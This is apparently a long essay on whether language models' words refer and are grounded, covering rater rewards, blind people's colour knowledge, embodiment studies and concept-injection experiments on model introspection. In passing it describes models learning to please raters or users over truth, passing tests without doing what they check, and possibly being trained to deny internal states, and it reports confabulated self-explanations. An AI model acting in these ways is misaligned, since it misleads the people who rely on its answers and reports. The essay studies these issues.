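SayCan is a convincing example, but the objection to CLIP is harder to defend. The same objection, that training gives a model no standard beyond the task itself, could be made about next-token prediction. If a model can predict text efficiently by tracking what the text describes, it may also be able to match a caption to a photograph of a dog efficiently by tracking the dog. There is evidence that training like CLIP's teaches a model little about sentence structure, which suggests that it can often match captions by cruder means. That is a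 reason to examine CLIP's internal states, as researchers did with Othello-GPT, rather than rule it out because of its objective.

### Truth or approval

The argument from post-training assumes that raters reward accuracy, but they can directly reward only answers they believe are accurate. Suppose they judge answers to 100 questions and are mistaken about ten of them. A model that always gave the true answer would win approval 90 times, while one that always gave the answer the raters believed would win it 100 times. When the raters are right, both models earn the same reward, so those rewards alone can't establish whether training selected a model's states to track the truth or the raters' beliefs.

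This is a serious problem for the claim that post-training gives a model's answers the function of being true, but less of a problem for the claim that the model's states refer. To predict what raters will believe about the capital of Australia, a model needs information about Canberra, and the raters' beliefs are connected to Canberra. A model that had learned to please raters could therefore have states about Canberra even if its answers had the function of matching the raters' beliefs rather than being true. Cojocariu would reply that only the raters are then connected to Canberra, but Coelho Mollo and Millière already allow information to pass through people.

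For some tasks, developers can also avoid raters by running a program against its tests or checking a calculation. These rewards don't depend on anyone's opinion of the particular answer, although a model may learn to pass a test without doing what the test was meant to check. Approval is more troublesome as a reward when it comes from the user, who may want comfort or agreement.

### Could an oven controller refer?

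Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's post for the Brains Blog, two readers argued that the account includes too much. Wolfgang Stegemann wrote that a thermometer's reading correlates with temperature although the thermometer understands nothing. That is true, but the account is not about understanding. Wojciech Kryszak chose a better example, the PID controller, a common device that keeps something like an oven at a set temperature. It measures the error, e, which is 10 if the oven should be at 180 degrees and is at 170, and calculates how much to adjust the heat:

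adjustment = K₁ × e + K₂ × (the sum of past errors) + K₃ × (how fast e is changing)

Engineers tune the three constants until the oven behaves as they want. The device's internal value for e carries information about the oven, and the engineers kept this arrangement for that reason. Kryszak asked how this differs from a language model, since people judge the success of both.

One answer is that the engineers chose the signal because they already knew what it measured, so its meaning derives from their purpose. A language model's states came from training rather than from anyone's choice of what each should measure, and researchers now have to work out what they do. The contrast is only partial, because developers chose what to reward, and some engineers let an algorithm tune a controller too.

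It may be better to accept that the controller has a very simple state about the temperature of the oven. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that simple systems can have states with content, and Sloman said something similar about the symbols in the simplest computers. If the sensor sticks at 170 degrees while the oven overheats, we do say that the controller has the temperature wrong. The drawback is that having a state about heat then takes very little, far less than having a concept of heat.

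### Contents that people don't share

Training could also give a model's states contents that match no human concept. The Othello result is a mild example. People usually describe a disc as black or white, but the simple probe worked when the researchers used it to detect whose disc it was. You can translate one description into the other if you know whose turn it is, but other states may have no such translation. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model may track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward without dividing things up as we do.

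For example, a model's post-training might reward the same advice, to rest and drink plenty of fluids, for influenza and several other illnesses. One internal state could then come to cover all of them. On the externalist view, the model's word "influenza" would still refer to influenza, because it came from people who use it that way. But the state behind the word might be about illnesses that call for rest, in which case the model would have the wrong concept. The mistake might not show until somebody asked a question with different answers for different illnesses.

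### Reference in profiles

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Joo Yull Rhee (2026) thinks the debate relies on too simple a picture of reference. He objects to what he calls "referential atomism", the habit of treating reference as a line from one expression to one thing. We can't inspect such a line in other people, so we decide that somebody is talking about Paris because they distinguish it from other places, answer questions about it, accept corrections and can return to the subject later. Rhee proposes that reference comes in "profiles", structured sets of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and social practices that together point to a particular thing or situation.

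According to Rhee, people build these profiles partly from perception and memory, while a model can form only a derivative version from the traces that people's interactions with the world leave in language. He accepts that reference can pass from speaker to speaker and that a model's states can carry information about the world through text. But he thinks neither point explains how a model uses the part of a profile that fits the context. For example, "Paris" needs different associations after a sentence about France than after one about Texas.

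His explanation is that training stores the profile as numerical relations spread across many weights, which may also store parts of other profiles. The context then produces a vector, h, and the model scores each possible next token, t, by comparing h with an output vector for that token, wₜ:

P(t) = exp(h · wₜ) / Σₛ exp(h · wₛ)

The sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. If "Texas" has changed h, tokens connected with the French city should score lower. Rhee cites internal features that respond to particular entities as evidence for profiles, but he calls this evidence indirect and does not think it shows that models refer as people do.

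This account helps explain what a model needs to talk sensibly about Paris, but it explains less well what makes the name "Paris" refer to the city. Luke's profile for Peano contained one false sentence, which described Gödel, yet he still referred to Peano. Rhee can explain this only by appealing to the historical chain he says his account extends. A profile is therefore closer to a concept than to reference, and a model could have a very detailed profile for Paris while its word "Paris" got its referent from people who have been there.

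## What text carries about perception, and what sensors and bodies add

Harnad would say that a model's profile of Paris lacks something, however rich it becomes, because the model has never seen a street or walked down one. This claim is easier to test with words like "red" and "furry", which name qualities people usually learn about through their senses. People born blind use these words too, and must have learned some of them from conversation.

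### What blind people know about appearance

John Locke supposed that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow and still think yellow was a texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested what blind people know about how animals look. They gave cards with animal names, in Braille or print, to 20 adults who were blind from birth and 20 who could see. Participants put some of the animals in order of size or height, and sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

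For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put the two in the same pile, then correlated the blind group's figures with the sighted group's. A correlation of 1 means both sets of figures rank the pairs in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers also compared each person's own piles with the sighted group's figures. The final column below shows how easily sighted people could describe their piles, on an index that is higher when people use few words and agree on them.

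| Feature | Blind group and sighted group | Average blind person and sighted group | Average sighted person and sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour. If they mainly remembered what sighted people had told them, they should have done best on it, because colour usually takes only a word or two to describe. Kim and colleagues think that blind people work out what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. If you know that a robin is a bird, you can infer that it has wings and feathers, but you can't infer that a polar bear is white from knowing that it is a bear.

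The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape, 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird, while 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot. Inference sometimes led to more accurate answers than sight. Most sighted participants said that sharks have skin, but 55% of blind participants correctly said that they have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

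The result for colour has other possible explanations. One is Locke's, that blind people can feel shapes but have no experience of colour to attach the words to, and Kim and colleagues say they can't fully rule this out. Another is that people rarely mention the colours of animals. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that the way sighted people talk does not help blind people learn typical animal colours. If that is right, the low score reflects how little information about these colours ordinary talk contains, and a learner with much more text might do better.

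*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), a later study from the same laboratory, examined what people understand about colour more generally. Blind and sighted people both judged that two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. Emma Barratt, who described the work for the British Psychological Society, noted that blind participants could make inferences about new objects from the objects' category alone, and that their knowledge almost certainly came from language. In one of the laboratory's studies, however, every sighted participant said that bananas are yellow and polar bears white, but only half of the blind participants did. People can apparently have a good understanding of how colour works while missing many of the particular facts.

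Blind people are still a poor stand-in for a text-only system, because they can touch, hear and move. Mamus et al. (2025), in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, asked blind and sighted people to convey words by silent gesture. Blind people produced a gesture less often than sighted people for animals and for objects that can't be handled, but about as often for things that can, such as bananas. Even for these, sighted people often made more than one gesture, while blind people typically made only one. Touch may therefore explain some of what blind people know about shape, but it can't explain what they know about the colours of stop signs, because colour has no counterpart in touch or hearing.

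Sighted people do seem to have an additional kind of colour knowledge. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* cites a review of brain studies that found a representation of colour knowledge derived from language in both blind and sighted people, and one derived from the senses only in people who had seen colours. A text-only model could at best have a counterpart of the language-derived representation. Harnad can accept this evidence, since he never thought that grounding required any particular sense. It counts more against Locke, because it shows that a person can reason well with a concept of colour that contains no sensation.

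### Colour and space in models trained on text

Abdou and colleagues (2021) and Patel and Pavlick (2022) found that models trained on text represent colours in a way consistent with human judgments, with red closer to orange than to green. Patel and Pavlick also found that models can build a spatial layout of a scene from a description of it. These results, which Milano and Nolfi (2026) recount in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, show that text contains some information about how things look and where they are.

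They didn't show that the models' colour words were connected to colours. If you space six colour names evenly around a colour circle and then move every name one place along, each name is on the wrong colour, but the distances between the names stay the same. This is a simple form of Newman's objection to matching structures. Human colour space is lopsided, so fewer rearrangements would fit it, but the lopsidedness is only more structure and doesn't connect the words to colours either.

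Milano and Nolfi also cite work by Merullo and colleagues, who connected the internal vectors of text-only models with those of models trained on images and captions. They used a linear map, a fixed matrix, W, that turns a vector x from one model into an approximation of the matching vector y from the other:

y ≈ Wx

It is impressive that such a simple map works, since the two models learned from different material. But finding W requires someone to supply matched pairs of x and y. The text model seems to have much of the right structure but to need outside help to align it with what cameras record.

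Milano and Nolfi are less convincing when they say that text-only models can infer an object's affordances, the actions it allows. The paper they cite for this, by Jones and colleagues (2022), is titled *Distributional semantics still can't account for affordances*.

Only a few studies have given blind people, sighted people and a language model the same task. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs with the same shape, such as a fairy-tale book, which is colourful to attract children, and an instruction manual, which isn't. A blind person's estimates correlated on average at 0.59 with those of a reference group of sighted people, compared with 0.72 for a sighted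 person's estimates. GPT-4's estimates correlated on average at 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted individuals.

The differences within each pair are more revealing. On these, GPT-4 correlated with the blind group at 0.60 but with the sighted group at only 0.23, a correlation that could easily be chance. This is roughly what you would expect if GPT-4 and blind people had both learned about colourfulness from language. Hauptman and colleagues think that blind people reason about why someone would make an object colourful, and they leave open whether GPT-4 does this or relies on its enormous memory. GPT-4's own explanations don't help much to settle this. For example, it justified its answer about instruction manuals by describing "most I've seen", as if it were drawing on visual experience.

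This result may not be about text alone. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained exclusively on text. Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, found that GPT-4's ratings of how strongly people associate 71 colours with various concepts correlated strongly with human ratings, but they call GPT-4 a multimodal model. If it learned from photographs too, its knowledge of fairy-tale books may have come partly from them. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, consider language models a powerful tool for separating what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses, but this works only if researchers know what the model was trained on.

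### Ratings of 4,442 words

Most of these experiments concern colour. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on a much wider range of features in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used two existing collections of human ratings, which share 4,442 words. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant or exciting they are. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what each word names through each of six senses and through actions with each of five parts of the body.

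This gave Xu and colleagues 18 features to test:

- Seven are non-sensorimotor: pleasantness, excitement, control, size, association with men or women, concreteness, and how easy the thing is to imagine.
- Six are sensory: touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight and internal sensations such as hunger.
- Five are motor: actions with the foot or leg, the hand or arm, the mouth or throat, the torso, and the rest of the head.

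The researchers gave the questions to 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, and ran each model four times. When they asked one model to what extent it experienced something through a sense, it kept replying that it had no body, so they asked to what extent "human beings" experience it instead.

On most of the non-sensorimotor features, the models' ratings correlated with the average human ratings at more than 0.50, and GPT-4 reached 0.93 for pleasantness. Correlations were significantly lower for the senses and the body. People also disagree about these ratings, so Xu and colleagues used agreement between individual people as a benchmark. Each comparison tests one of the four models on one feature, which gives 28, 24 and 20 comparisons in the three groups. The table counts those in which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed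 with each other.

| | Non-sensorimotor | Sensory | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four models | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |
| GPT-4 alone | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |

Every success on a sensory or motor feature was GPT-4's.

Xu and colleagues also compared how the ratings arrange words, by treating each word's ratings as coordinates and measuring the distances between words. Suppose people's ratings for smell, sight and taste are 3, 4 and 5 for pasta; 2, 4 and 5 for noodles; and 4, 5 and 0 for roses. The distance from pasta to noodles is 1, and from pasta to roses it is √(1² + 1² + 5²), or about 5.2. A model has the same arrangement as a person if its distances rank the pairs of words in the same order, from closest to farthest.

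For the two OpenAI models, agreement on this measure was only about 0.02 lower for sensory features than for non-sensorimotor ones, but about 0.21 lower for motor features. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both sensory and motor features, with no significant difference between the two types. Xu and colleagues fairly summarise the overall pattern as a decline in similarity from non-sensorimotor to sensory features, with the least for motor features, but the decline is uneven in both pairs of models.

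They then asked whether training on images had helped. They classed GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on text and images, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM as trained on text alone. In human ratings, some features correlate strongly with sight, such as how easy a thing is to imagine (0.69), and others hardly at all, such as taste (0.01). If images helped, the model trained on them should have its biggest advantage on the features most correlated with sight. Both pairs showed this pattern. A feature's correlation with sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, and about 26% in Gemini's over PaLM.

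But the models in each pair also differed in other ways, and Xu and colleagues admit that they couldn't isolate the effect of images. In one of their checks, DeepSeek-V3, a later text model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so better training on text may close some of the gap that they attribute to images.

They suggest that the motor features were hardest either because people may seldom write about how they move or because knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The more recent *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that further training on some of the Lancaster ratings substantially improved a model's ratings. The model improved without a body, which favours the idea that the information was scarce in its original training text. An embodiment theorist can reply that the ratings it was further trained on came from people with bodies.

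To rate how far people experience flowers by smelling them, you need to know that people smell flowers, but you could give the perfect answer without being able to tell jasmine from petrol. A low score therefore shows a gap in a model's knowledge about people, and a high score wouldn't show that it could recognise anything. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, such gaps make the model's concepts less like ours, because some relations are missing or wrong. For an externalist, "jasmine" refers to jasmine whatever the score. Harnad, who thinks language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, would expect low scores but wouldn't change his mind if they rose, since the test involves only words.

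### How a model connects a word with a scene

A model that is given a scene needs some way to get from the scene to the right word. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for this mechanism in small models they trained from scratch, mainly using transcripts of children talking with adults. The transcripts also contain notes about what is going on, such as "runs to toy box".

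Wu and colleagues gave each word two tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. The word "book", for example, has a scene-book token and a speech-book token. When training starts, the model connects scene-book no more closely with speech-book than with speech-giraffe, so any link between the two "book" tokens must come from training.

To test for a link, they gave the model a note saying that a child asked for a new book, followed by the child's words "I love this". They then measured how much more probable speech-book was than it would have been after a note about a toy:

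G = log P(speech-book | scene-book) − log P(speech-book | scene-toy)

If the probabilities were 0.08 and 0.02, G would be log₂(0.08/0.02), or 2 bits. They averaged G over 100 nouns, using ten contexts for each noun and each of the other 99 nouns in turn as the wrong word.

G grew steadily during training in transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, but hardly grew in LSTMs, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a running summary. The transformers did more than count which tokens occur together. Early in training, G was larger for words whose two tokens often appeared near each other, but this relation later weakened while G kept rising.

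The researchers traced the effect to attention heads, several of which sit in each layer of a transformer and can draw on different tokens. In a 12-layer model, certain heads around the seventh and eighth layers, which Wu and colleagues call aggregate heads, carried information from scene-book to the position just before the missing word. When the researchers switched these heads off, the model's surprisal (−log P, which is higher when the correct word is less probable) rose from 4.77 to 5.62. When they switched off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, it was 4.76.

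The intervention shows that the model uses these heads to choose the word. But in the main experiment the "scene" is a note written by a person, so the model has learned to connect one set of words with another. Wu and colleagues accept that you could call this symbol binding, the connection of symbols with each other. Coelho Mollo and Millière's term for it is relational grounding.

A further experiment replaced the notes with photographs and dialogues about them. The images went through a vision network trained only on images, so it could not have learned from captions to link images with words. To create a mismatch, the researchers had an image generator paint over the object in question. The effect was smaller but followed the same pattern. Late in training, switching off the aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. The researchers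 also found many heads that behave like aggregate heads in LLaVA, a full-sized model that takes images, but did not systematically test whether the model depends on them.

The photographs make this a much better case for Coelho Mollo and Millière. The heads carry information about what is in the picture, and training strengthened them because that information improved predictions. This comes close to meeting both of their conditions. Harnad would point out that the model still does nothing with a book except name it. Neither side learns much about text-only systems, which have no scene for such a mechanism to use.

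### Training a model to move things

To meet Harnad's motor requirement, a model must act. The closest current robotics comes is the vision-language-action model, such as Google's Gemini Robotics or the π series from the company Physical Intelligence. Developers start with a model that has learned from text and images. They then train it on demonstrations that each combine camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup on the saucer" and a record of the robot's movements. The model learns to produce the movements from the images and the instruction. The robot therefore starts with whatever the model learned about cups from its earlier training on text and images.

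*Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) points out a weakness in this method. Training typically scores a predicted movement by its distance from the recorded one, and leaves the model to learn how movements relate to words. But a small change in movement can change which verb applies. If the recorded gripper stops at the side of a cup, a prediction that goes two centimetres further pushes the cup, while one that is two centimetres too high may still only touch it. Both might get the same score, so a model can have low error without having learned the difference between "touch" and "push".

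Few studies have examined how training on robot actions affects the concepts a model already had. In *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), researchers examined vectors that the model stores in each layer and adds to its calculations. A vector has a recognisable meaning if the tokens it makes more likely are related, such as "slow", "slowly" and "gradual". The researchers found that training on robot actions hardly changed the proportion of vectors with recognisable meanings, even though the trained model outputs only actions. They also found vectors in every layer that made action tokens more likely.

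The same proportion of vectors have recognisable meanings before and after training, which rules out the possibility that learning to act wipes out what the model learned from text. But the proportion could stay the same even if the vectors connected with cups had changed a good deal, so it can't establish that the training only adds control of a robot and leaves the concepts alone. And if tokens for actions appear in every layer, the model doesn't simply finish interpreting the instruction and then pass it to a separate part that moves the arm.

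*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) reports a similar finding about images. Taxonomic knowledge is knowledge of kinds, for example that a robin is a bird. Kim and colleagues think blind people rely on this same knowledge, so it may be the part of a concept that gains least from images. Colour or weight would be a harder test of what can be learned from text alone.

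Milano and Nolfi took the opposite approach, training a network that learned words only through action. It controlled a simulated agent on a small grid of balls, boxes and keys, and learned to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key". Its word vectors initially contained no information about meaning. After training on 10,000 demonstrations, it completed between 85% and 95% of its tasks. For each of the 108 instructions, the researchers then listed the 15 most similar instructions in each model and measured how much the lists overlapped. The overlap between the action network and three large language models was between 0.68 and 0.70, compared with about 0.13 expected by chance. Their abstract gives a slightly higher figure of up to 0.73.

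Milano and Nolfi take this as evidence that language and action lead to a shared organisation of meaning. But the 108 instructions combine six verb phrases, three objects and six colours in every possible way, so each instruction shares its verb phrase with 17 others. If two models both ranked those 17 as the closest and agreed on nothing else, their lists of the closest k instructions would overlap by k/17 on average. The table compares this with the measured overlap for Llama, one of the language models.

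| Instructions compared (k) | Measured overlap | Overlap if the models agreed only on verb phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The measured overlap grows almost in proportion to k, as you would expect if the models agreed on broad groups of instructions but hardly at all on which instructions within a group are most alike. When the researchers compared only the closest instruction, the models disagreed about 95% of the time. So the experiment is good evidence that text and action can lead to the same broad groups, but only weak evidence of finer agreement. Milano and Nolfi caution that similar geometry doesn't establish the same grounding.

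The training also falls short of what Harnad has in mind. Milano and Nolfi say that their agent learns from the consequences of its own actions, but during training it copied the moves of a program that could already do the tasks. Most training on robot demonstrations has the same limitation. A castaway who only watched recordings of someone else choosing mushrooms could not learn from getting sick after a bad choice. In this respect, such networks resemble the imaginary S-model, which learned from recordings of other people's lives.

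### An experiment that could separate the views

According to *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, if there are no measurable differences between the concepts of a grounded system and those of a text-only model, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the question at hand. This seems a fair rule for concepts. The difficulty is that most comparisons so far involve systems that differ in several ways at once, as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 do. A better experiment would start with one text-trained model and make four copies of it:

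- The acting copy controls a robot in a kitchen, and its training rewards it when it completes a task.
- The recording copy never controls anything, but learns to predict everything that the acting copy's cameras and joints recorded.
- The scrambled copy gets the same recordings with the wrong instructions attached, to show how much any extra training changes the model.
- The text copy reads detailed written accounts of the same sessions.

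Researchers could then disconnect the robot and ask all four copies written questions about situations that never arose in the kitchen, such as whether a colander would keep rain off your head. They could then connect each copy to the same new camera, using a linear map fitted to a few named objects. Finally, they could ask each copy to find an unfamiliar object from a description, as the girl at the zoo found the zebra.

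If the acting copy did clearly better than the recording copy, that would support Harnad, because the two would have had the same information and differed only in whether they acted and faced the results. Coelho Mollo and Millière could also explain that result, since rewards for success would have selected for different states. If the two copies did equally well and both beat the text copy, the images and movements would matter more than the acting. If the text copy needed no more named objects than the others to find its way around with the camera, its text must already have supplied most of the structure, as Merullo's results suggest it might. This outcome would be the hardest for Harnad. None of these results would count for or against the externalists, since they think the word "colander" refers to colanders in all four copies.

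Harnad could object that all four copies learned language before they encountered a kitchen, which he regards as the wrong order. The experiment would then need a fifth model that learned to handle cups and colanders before reading about them. This would be expensive, but it would test his claim that nobody can ground a language model from the top down.

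## Whether a model's words for its own states track those states

If a model writes that it is "thinking about" a problem, is "unsure" of a date or didn't "intend" to use a word, whatever these expressions refer to should be inside the model. Grounding them doesn't require physical training, although training a robot in a kitchen might show what connects the word "colander" with colanders. Sloman held that a machine's first symbols refer to its own parts, so internal reflection should be most likely to ground words for the model's own states.

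On the externalist view, a model's word "unsure" already refers to uncertainty, even if the model has no such state. Internal reflection would also connect the model's use of the word to a state of its own.

### What a self-report must depend on

Without such a connection, a model may only be reciting a correct description of itself. A self-report denotes an inner state only if it depends causally on that state, by a path that doesn't run through the model's own visible output or through general knowledge about models. Let s and s′ be two values of the state, x the visible text so far and r the report. The test then requires that

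P(r | do(s), x) ≠ P(r | do(s′), x)

where "do" means that an experimenter sets the state directly. Keeping x fixed blocks the path through the text. General knowledge can't explain the difference either, because what a model has learned about language models stays the same when somebody briefly alters its activations.

Passing this test isn't enough. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating units that push it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", a natural way to answer the question, and the stimulation makes it add "love". The report depends on the state, but the model would have said "thinking about" anyway, so nothing in it had to register that it was having a thought.

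Lindsey therefore sets four criteria. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state, and that dependence must not go through the model's output. The report must also come from an internal representation of the state, such as "a thought about love", and not simply turn the state into a word. He admits that his experiments give only indirect evidence that this last criterion is met.

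### Predicting and describing oneself

Earlier experiments compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict properties of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, and a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, so they concluded that it had privileged access to information about itself.

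Song, Hu and Mahowald replied in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that the two models might differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. They asked models direct questions about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical. According to a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers matched the probabilities it gave to sentences no better than they matched another model's probabilities. You can also predict your answer to a sum by doing the sum, without inspecting any of your mental states. Lindsey prefers to call this kind of ability self-modelling and to reserve "introspection" for access to one's own states.

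Lindsey also describes work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky choices without describing the behaviour to them. When asked about their attitude to lotteries, the models called themselves risk-seeking. They could not have copied this description from the training examples, but the training could have strengthened the idea of risk in everything they wrote, as the stimulation did with "love". One way to check would be to ask the models to describe a cautious accountant. If they called the accountant risk-seeking too, their self-description would not be specific to themselves.

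A related experiment by Plunkett and colleagues is harder to explain in this way. They trained versions of GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights, so that one feature of an option might count for much more than another. The models could report these weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. They could not have inferred random weights from general knowledge, and a vague push towards one idea would not produce the right weight for each feature.

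### The temperature dispute

The critics also disagree about what introspection is. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. They reject a model's account of how it wrote a creative piece as introspection, but accept a case in which a model correctly inferred its own sampling temperature.

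Temperature, T, is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. The software divides each token's score by T before converting the scores into probabilities. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of about 0.88 when T is 1 and 0.73 when T is 2. A higher temperature produces more surprising text, so the model can guess the temperature from the text it has produced. Comșa and Shanahan call this kind of inference a minimal example of introspection, presumably without consciousness.

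In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that this definition is too weak. They say introspection requires a process that gives more reliable information about the system's internal states than any process that needs as little computation and is available to an outsider without special knowledge. Models' reports of their own temperature fail this test, because models were no better at predicting their own temperature than that of other models, and another model could make the same inference from the same text.

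A word can refer to your own state even if you don't know that state better than others do. A doctor with a thermometer may know more about your fever than you do, and your word "fever" still refers to it. But if a model learns about itself only by reading its own output, it is in the same position as any other reader, and internal reflection adds nothing. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) contrasts this with hunger, which you can notice without watching your own behavior.

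Temperature is also an unusually bad candidate for introspection. The software applies it after the network has computed its scores, so it can affect the network only through the tokens already chosen. The negative result is therefore weak evidence about states that arise inside the network.

### Injecting a thought

Lindsey altered such states directly. His work, which Anthropic announced in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), used a method called concept injection. To find a pattern for "bread", he recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words:

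v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

He then multiplied this pattern by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activations at one layer while the model answered a different question. In the prompt, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

The injection continued while the model replied, so it could push the model towards talking about bread. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model said it had noticed a thought, named the right concept and gave a coherent answer. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the thought from its own words. With 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The released models he tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials without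 an injection, though that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

These figures make a positive report much more informative than a negative one. Suppose a model answers yes on 20 of 100 trials with an injection and on none of 100 without. A yes then means there was an injection, but after a no the chance that there was one is still 80/180, or 44%. Some of the failures in Lindsey's experiments were contradictions. After he injected "ocean", the model once replied that it didn't detect anything and added that the ocean was calm.

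Lindsey found that injecting a concept did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions that should get the answer no, which is evidence against the injection simply making models say yes. To test whether the model said yes only because that let it talk about the concept, he used a new prompt that let it name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

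The result depended much more on whether Lindsey explained the set-up to the model. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised what he had injected.

### Noticing without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Their best rates for naming the right concept were only 13.9% and 12.9%. Neither model claimed to detect an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

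Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those answers were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partly recognised the injected concept, their mistakes should have resembled it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something odd has happened but cannot identify it, and that they name the right concept only when the injection pushes their output towards it.

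They tested this by stopping the injection before Qwen began to answer. Qwen detected nearly as many injections as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often when they had injected the concept at a middle or late layer. The timing of its guesses also supports their view. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones could take around 43, perhaps because the injection needed time to overcome the model's default guess.

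Their controls also show how easily such results can mislead. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say yes when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at a layer and strength where it said yes more often about itself, 29% of the time an injection made it claim to feel that it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think some introspection took place, because Qwen said yes more often to the question about its own injection than to any of these control questions.

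The parts of "I detect an injected thought about bread" may therefore have different causes. The claim to detect something depends on an internal signal, while "bread" may come from the same kind of push as "love" did in Lindsey's example. But the signal must depend partly on content, because Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 did better with abstract nouns such as "justice" than with other kinds of concept. Lindsey suggested that any anomaly detector might respond only to certain patterns.

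Other replications also found a signal, but it depended heavily on the prompt. Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false positives across a range of prompts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so this isn't an independent check. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues confined the injection to the first turn of the conversation in *Latent Introspection* (2026) and still found signs of it in Qwen-32B and Llama-70B. Giving the models information about introspection helped Qwen but reduced Llama's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

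A model can also fail to report an internal signal. When Qwen or Llama wrongly denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald often found that its middle layers favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection, but later layers reversed this preference. Macar and colleagues think post-training largely brings out the ability to report injections. If so, post-training may also teach a model to deny states it could have reported.

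### Whether a model meant to say it

Lindsey's evidence about intention may be better for studying grounding. He showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind and put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident.

He repeated this after injecting the pattern for "bread" while the model read the sentence, before "bread" appeared in its reply. The model was now more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Injecting the pattern for another word didn't have the same effect, nor did injecting the pattern for "bread" only after the reply. Because the visible conversation was the same each time, the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier activations, which normally carry information about what it is going to say.

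The made-up reason shows how narrow this ability is. The model's claim that it meant to say something can depend on the right internal state even when the reason it gives next does not.

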